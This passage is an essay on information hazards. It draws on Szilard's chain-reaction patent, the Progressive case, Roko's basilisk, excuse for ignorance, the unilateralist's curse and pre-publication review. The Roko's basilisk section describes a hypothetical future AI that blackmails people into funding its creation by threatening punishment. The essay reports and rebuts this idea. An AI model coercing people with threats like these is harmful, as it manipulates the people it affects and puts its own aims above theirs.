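Defence is often the strongest reason to publish, because people cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, believed that the country's security lay in informed public debate rather than secrecy. Warren replied that the public could have that debate without the technical details of the bomb. His reply is fair when the danger lies in the details, but it fails for an idea hazard, where even a vague account may give a capable reader all she needs. Anyone who wants to warn the public about such a hazard has to decide how much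 of the idea to reveal.

Finally, attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers such an attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The same thing happened in the *Progressive* case. By suing, the government revealed that Morland had got something right, and newspapers then printed letters that described the secret or listed where to find it. However, this objection applies only to public suppression, because an author attracts no attention by deciding not to write something or by warning the people concerned in private.

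If she waits, she can also change her mind and publish later, but she cannot undo publication. Warren relied on a similar asymmetry when he wrote that a judge's error can be corrected but a nuclear war cannot. This favours waiting in doubtful cases, though not indefinitely. If a remedy takes ten years to build and attackers will find the idea in five, each year of silence takes away a year of work on the remedy that cannot be recovered.

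## Can an idea be harmful before anyone has worked through it?

A chemist publishes a new way of joining two kinds of molecule. A reader objects that the method might help someone make a poison, although he cannot say which poison or how. The chemist replies that she has thought about this and sees no danger. Neither has derived a harmful consequence, so they are arguing about what other people might find.

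People who call such an idea harmful may mean any of three things:

1. It is doing harm now.
2. It creates a risk, because someone may later derive a consequence from it and use that to do harm.
3. It harms only the people who think it through.

To show that an idea is doing harm now, one has to find somebody it has made worse off. People can't act on a consequence that no one has drawn, but an idea may do harm in other ways. For example, if the chemist's neighbours hear of the reader's worry and lose sleep over it, they are worse off even if the worry is baseless.

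Showing that an idea creates a risk requires some estimate of how likely people are to derive a harmful consequence from it and use it, and of how much damage they would do. The absence of harm so far is only weak evidence that the idea is safe, because people may take decades to find such a consequence.

An idea might harm only those who think it through. Suppose a woman inherits her parents' letters, and by comparing the dates she could work out that the man who brought her up was not her father. She may enjoy reading the letters if she never makes the comparison. To support a claim of this kind, one has to show that drawing the conclusion hurts people, and that hearing the premises or being warned about them does not.

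A poisonous mushroom is poisonous before anyone eats it, because its chemistry determines what it would do. Premises likewise determine their consequences before anyone derives them. The risk an idea poses depends on its content, but also on whether its readers will derive those consequences or want to misuse them.

### Unseen harms and unseen benefits

The chemist's failure to find a danger is evidence of safety only to the extent that she was likely to find one if it existed. Suppose she starts out 10 per cent confident that the method has a harmful use. If her search had a 50 per cent chance of revealing such a use, finding nothing should lower her confidence to about 5 per cent. If it had only a 5 per cent chance, her confidence should fall only to about 9.5 per cent. Even a long search can miss an implication, as when Frege worked on his system for years without noticing the contradiction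 in it.

The alarmed reader is in no better position, because he has only a credence, and no theorem supports it in the way that the density of primes supports a bet on whether a 1,000-digit number is prime. His objection also applies to every published idea. The consequences that nobody has drawn from the chemist's method may include a cheaper medicine, an antidote, or a proof that the method cannot produce poisons. If he assigns a one-in-a-million chance to the method causing some unspecified catastrophe, he has no obvious reason to assign a lower chance to it preventing one.

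The record of similar ideas is one kind of evidence that can break this tie. Suppose chemists have published 300 comparable methods and none has led to serious harm. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of harmful cases and two to the total, which gives a probability of 1/302 that the next method will lead to serious harm. This is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on which methods count as comparable, and recent ones have had little time to lead to harm.

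It also matters how much work it takes to derive an idea's harmful and beneficial uses. If a harmful use would take a few steps and kitchen equipment, while the benefits would take a laboratory ten years, the harm will probably come first. It is hard to estimate the length of a derivation that nobody has made, but a critic may be able to supply part of it. A critic who can describe four steps towards a poison and say what is missing from the fifth has a much stronger objection than one who says only that something might go wrong.

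Whether to publish the method also depends on who is likely to study it. Suppose 50 well-meaning researchers and one malicious person study it, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of finding what they are looking for, if it exists. The researchers then have about a 39 per cent chance of finding a benefit within a year, and the malicious person has a 1 per cent chance of finding a harm. This favours publication unless the harm would be much greater than the benefit. It might be, since one person can sometimes do great damage alone, while a new medicine needs a factory and willing patients.

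### Szilard's secret patent

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. The year before, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, a particle with no electric charge. Szilard reasoned that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons. Such a reaction might power industry or a bomb.

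Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and tried to keep it secret by giving it to the armed forces. The War Office refused the offer in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted it the following February, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The patent did not appear in print until 1949.

In 1934 Szilard knew of no element that would behave as he needed. The patent describes a chain that alternates between carbon and beryllium and relies on double neutrons, which nobody had observed. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction absorbs energy. In a passage he cut from the final version, he named uranium and thorium as candidates, but he did not foresee that their nuclei could split.

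Nobody could have derived an atomic bomb from this patent by reasoning alone, because it lacked the empirical fact that uranium nuclei can split. Scientists discovered this process, called fission, at the end of 1938. Someone still had to connect fission with a chain reaction, and Szilard had already done most of that thinking. An article in Physics Today (1976) reports that he had been working through the elements and had not quite reached uranium when he heard about fission in January 1939.

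In 1934, Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium without realising it, and the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces. The delay therefore came partly from a missing fact and partly from physicists' failure to interpret results they already had.

Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction was doing no harm in 1934, but he was right that it created a risk. A physicist could still have reasonably dismissed his patent at the time, because it relied on hypothetical "double neutrons" and no element was known to sustain the reaction. The case is famous because fission was later discovered. Inventors who kept an idea secret for fear of a discovery that never came are mostly forgotten, so Szilard's success is weak evidence of how often such fears are justified.

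Szilard's colleagues disliked his precautions. They suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents, and they found scientific secrecy alien. Even those who felt most responsible for the results of their discoveries thought that interfering with open criticism would damage science. Here, criticism might have ruled out the double neutrons and led someone to test uranium sooner. That would have been good for physics, but it might also have given Nazi Germany several more years to work on a bomb.

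The discovery of fission made the danger much more specific, but physicists still found it hard to agree on secrecy. *Scientists with a secret*, in Physics Today, says that in the spring of 1939 one group made a concerted attempt to restrict knowledge of chain reactions. Physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on the community blog LessWrong about a future artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human. LessWrong's own account explains it with two characters, Alice and Bob:

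1. Alice lives now, and Bob is a computer program that will exist in the future. Alice can predict exactly what Bob will do.
2. Bob will reward Alice if she has left him money and punish her if she has not.
3. Alice foresees this, so she has a reason to pay before Bob exists.
4. An AI that wanted what was best for humanity would want people to have built it as early as possible. It might therefore punish those who knew about threats to human survival and did not give all their spare income to reducing them.
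5. The threat works only on people who can predict the AI's behaviour, so it would be aimed particularly at those who had thought about this argument.

Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

Under standard decision theory, the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat, because punishing people cannot change what they did. Roko relied on a rival theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, which lets agents take account of how well others can predict their choices. Yudkowsky replied angrily that such blackmailers could have a motive to follow through only if people thought about them in sufficient detail. He deleted the post and banned the topic.

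The only evidence of harm at the time is a second-hand report. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. The person remained anonymous. The report is plausible, and nightmares are a real harm, but a frightening argument can cause them whether or not it is sound. Yudkowsky gave preventing more nightmares as one of his reasons for the ban.

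His other reason was a fear of what someone might derive later. He wrote afterward that he had never believed Roko's version but "was afraid some unknown variant of it" might be dangerous. He saw no benefit in exposing people to the argument, so he did not think he had to weigh this fear against one. He seems wrong about the benefit, since Roko offered the argument as an objection to a proposed AI design, and designers would need to know if some variant did work.

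A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says that people should have discussed Roko's argument openly until they either refuted it or abandoned the AI design. Another participant replies that a real danger should first be discussed in private, and that a transparently bad argument is not important to discuss. The reply is sensible when nobody yet knows whether the argument is dangerous or transparently bad. But as the commenter points out, no private group contained everyone who might design such an AI, and Roko had to trust whoever he told to handle the warning well.

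The claim that the argument harms only those who think it through has the least support. It requires that detailed thought give a future AI a motive, and that people be capable of such thought. Yudkowsky doubted from the start that anyone, including himself, knew enough to do this. In 2014 he wrote that nobody on Earth could get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. An AI would also do better to let people believe the threat and then not spend resources carrying it out. As far as Yudkowsky knew, the argument did not work and nobody had fallen victim to it.

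A warning against thinking about an idea in detail is hard to test, because testing it seems to require that same detailed thought. One way around this is to refuse all such threats as a policy, which removes the motive for making them without requiring anyone to study a particular threat. Yudkowsky recommended this in his first reply, although nobody has yet worked out formally how to rule out such blackmail.

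Other users had promptly rejected Roko's reasoning, but Yudkowsky deleted their criticism along with the argument, and for several years the ban prevented members from explaining on the site what was wrong with it. RationalWiki, an outside website, became the main source of information. Its editors thought Roko was urging people to support Yudkowsky's project, when he was criticising it. Journalists took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's members believed the argument. An anxious reader could therefore find the threat more easily than the objections to it.

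This does not show that bans usually fail, because, as another commenter notes, nobody hears about the successful ones. But even when a ban succeeds, people who have already encountered the idea have no public refutation to read. Yudkowsky worried that explaining why an argument fails might help someone repair it. That risk is real, but it matters less once the argument has spread widely, as this one had by 2014.

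### Must authors answer for what they did not foresee?

Suppose the chemist publishes her method and somebody later uses it to make a poison. Whether she is to blame depends partly on what kind of ignorance she had. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) adopts the philosopher Rik Peels's view that ignorance of a truth fully excuses a person only if she believed it was false or never considered it. If she considered it and suspended judgement, she is still partly to blame, but less than if she had known. This ignorance can be about what her action will lead to, which Peels calls lack of foresight.

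In Peels's example, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. The father has no reason to suspect this, so he is blameless. In another version, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. He assumes that the family opened it and gives it to her anyway, which is reckless.

Kubyshkina and colleagues represent this using the worlds a person considers possible. The father has an excuse if "the chocolate might be poisoned" is true but is not true in any of the other worlds he considers. Some of these worlds may leave the statement neither true nor false, which represents that he has never thought about it. The news report adds a world where the statement is true, which removes his excuse. If the report contradicts something he already knows, he may disregard it and keep the excuse.

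On this account, the chemist has an excuse until someone gives her a reason to think about poisons. The reader's vague objection should not be enough, because everyone already knows that people may misuse any idea. If a reminder of this removed the excuse, no author would ever have one. The chemist has a duty to investigate once someone gives her a specific place to look, such as a particular poison or a suspicious reaction.

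The logic is harsher than it first appears because it keeps a form of logical omniscience. If an author considers a possibility where p and a chain of a hundred conditionals leading from it are all true, she counts as considering the final conclusion and has no excuse for missing it. It would be fairer to let the excuse depend on how hard the conclusion is to derive. That would also avoid wrongly excusing everyone who never thought about a danger. A doctor who could have worked out in a minute that two drugs are unsafe together is to blame even if the question never occurred to her.

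Bostrom suggests that the physicists whose research led to nuclear weapons may have been excusably naive about its consequences, but that scientists today have seen too many examples to claim the same excuse. He adds that much of the physicists' naivety was avoidable as early as 1933, as Szilard's case shows. However, one person's foresight does not prove that others were negligent, and Szilard's colleagues had good reasons to doubt his scheme. A duty to look for dangers is easier to defend in fields where earlier discoveries have proved dangerous. An author who looked and found nothing is not to blame for what follows, though she may still have a duty to help once the harm is known, for instance by explaining her method to those who have to respond.

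### When any one person can publish

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can publish an idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model this with N people who all want what is best for everyone. Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative if publishing would do more harm than good. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero publishes. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the chance that at least one person publishes is

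1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, the results are:

| People who could publish | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one person can stop a publication. If V is +1 and four people each have a veto, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them will block a paper that should appear.

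Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They can share their reasons, vote, imagine how a vote would go, or demand a higher estimate before they act. If the values of ideas follow a bell curve around zero, the best threshold for four people is about 1. This threshold reduces the chance of publication from 50 to 9 per cent when V is −1, but only from 99.9 to 94 per cent when V is +1.

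The model assumes that people make independent errors. If nobody has noticed a harmful consequence, they may all be too optimistic for the same reason, and a vote among twenty will approve the paper. Sharing reasons is more useful here, because one person who has seen the danger can explain it to the others. But to share reasons they may have to spread the idea, which could be the step in dispute. They also have to know the others exist. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that fission might lead to an immensely powerful explosion, and he could only assume, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments.

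Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own principle, that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may simply be more memorable, that a fair vote might include outsiders, and that other pressures may have made people too obedient in the past.

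*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that those pressures are still strong, and that anyone who urges caution should point to specific harms. This is good advice for most ideas, but it is less helpful when the worry is about a consequence nobody has worked out. Even then, a critic can point to the field's record or to part of a derivation. One commenter recommends that people think alone but act together, which would preserve the independent judgement that makes a vote informative.

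### Review before release

Institutions already deal with many cases of this kind. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should pass it on to the next stage, because drug development includes many later tests for such dangers. He thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has no such protection.

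Once an idea is published, there may be no later stage at which anyone can stop it, so publishing is often more like selling a drug than like passing it on for testing. A limited review before release would add a chance to stop it. In the early 2000s, two studies appeared that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals later agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for resuming the research.

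The rules of a review affect its errors as much as the choice of reviewers does. In the model above, suppose that five reviewers judge a paper whose true value is +1. If each has a veto, they have a 58 per cent chance of blocking it, compared with 3 per cent if blocking takes a majority. A majority also has a 3 per cent chance of approving a paper whose value is −1, while an author who decides alone has a 16 per cent chance of publishing it. These figures again assume independent errors, so the reviewers should differ in what they know and how they would look for problems.

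Reviewers may share an author's interests as well as her blind spots. Armstrong complains that scientists who altered flu viruses defended their work with internal reviews and reviews by researchers with similar priorities. Bostrom suggests bringing in outsiders, because scholars tend to favour their own fields. But he also reports the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that people with access to secrets gain power and status, which gives them a reason to keep too much hidden. Every exception to openness may also weaken the general habit of telling the truth openly, a danger Bostrom calls a norm hazard.

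Review also takes time, and most ideas do not need it. Bostrom thinks it is often best to proceed as if a possible hazard did not exist. A review makes most sense when similar ideas have done serious harm, or when a critic can describe some of the steps by which the new idea could lead to such harm. The reviewers then need a deadline and a specific question, such as whether they can work out the missing step. Without a deadline, a review could hold back any idea forever, because no search can rule out an unseen harm.
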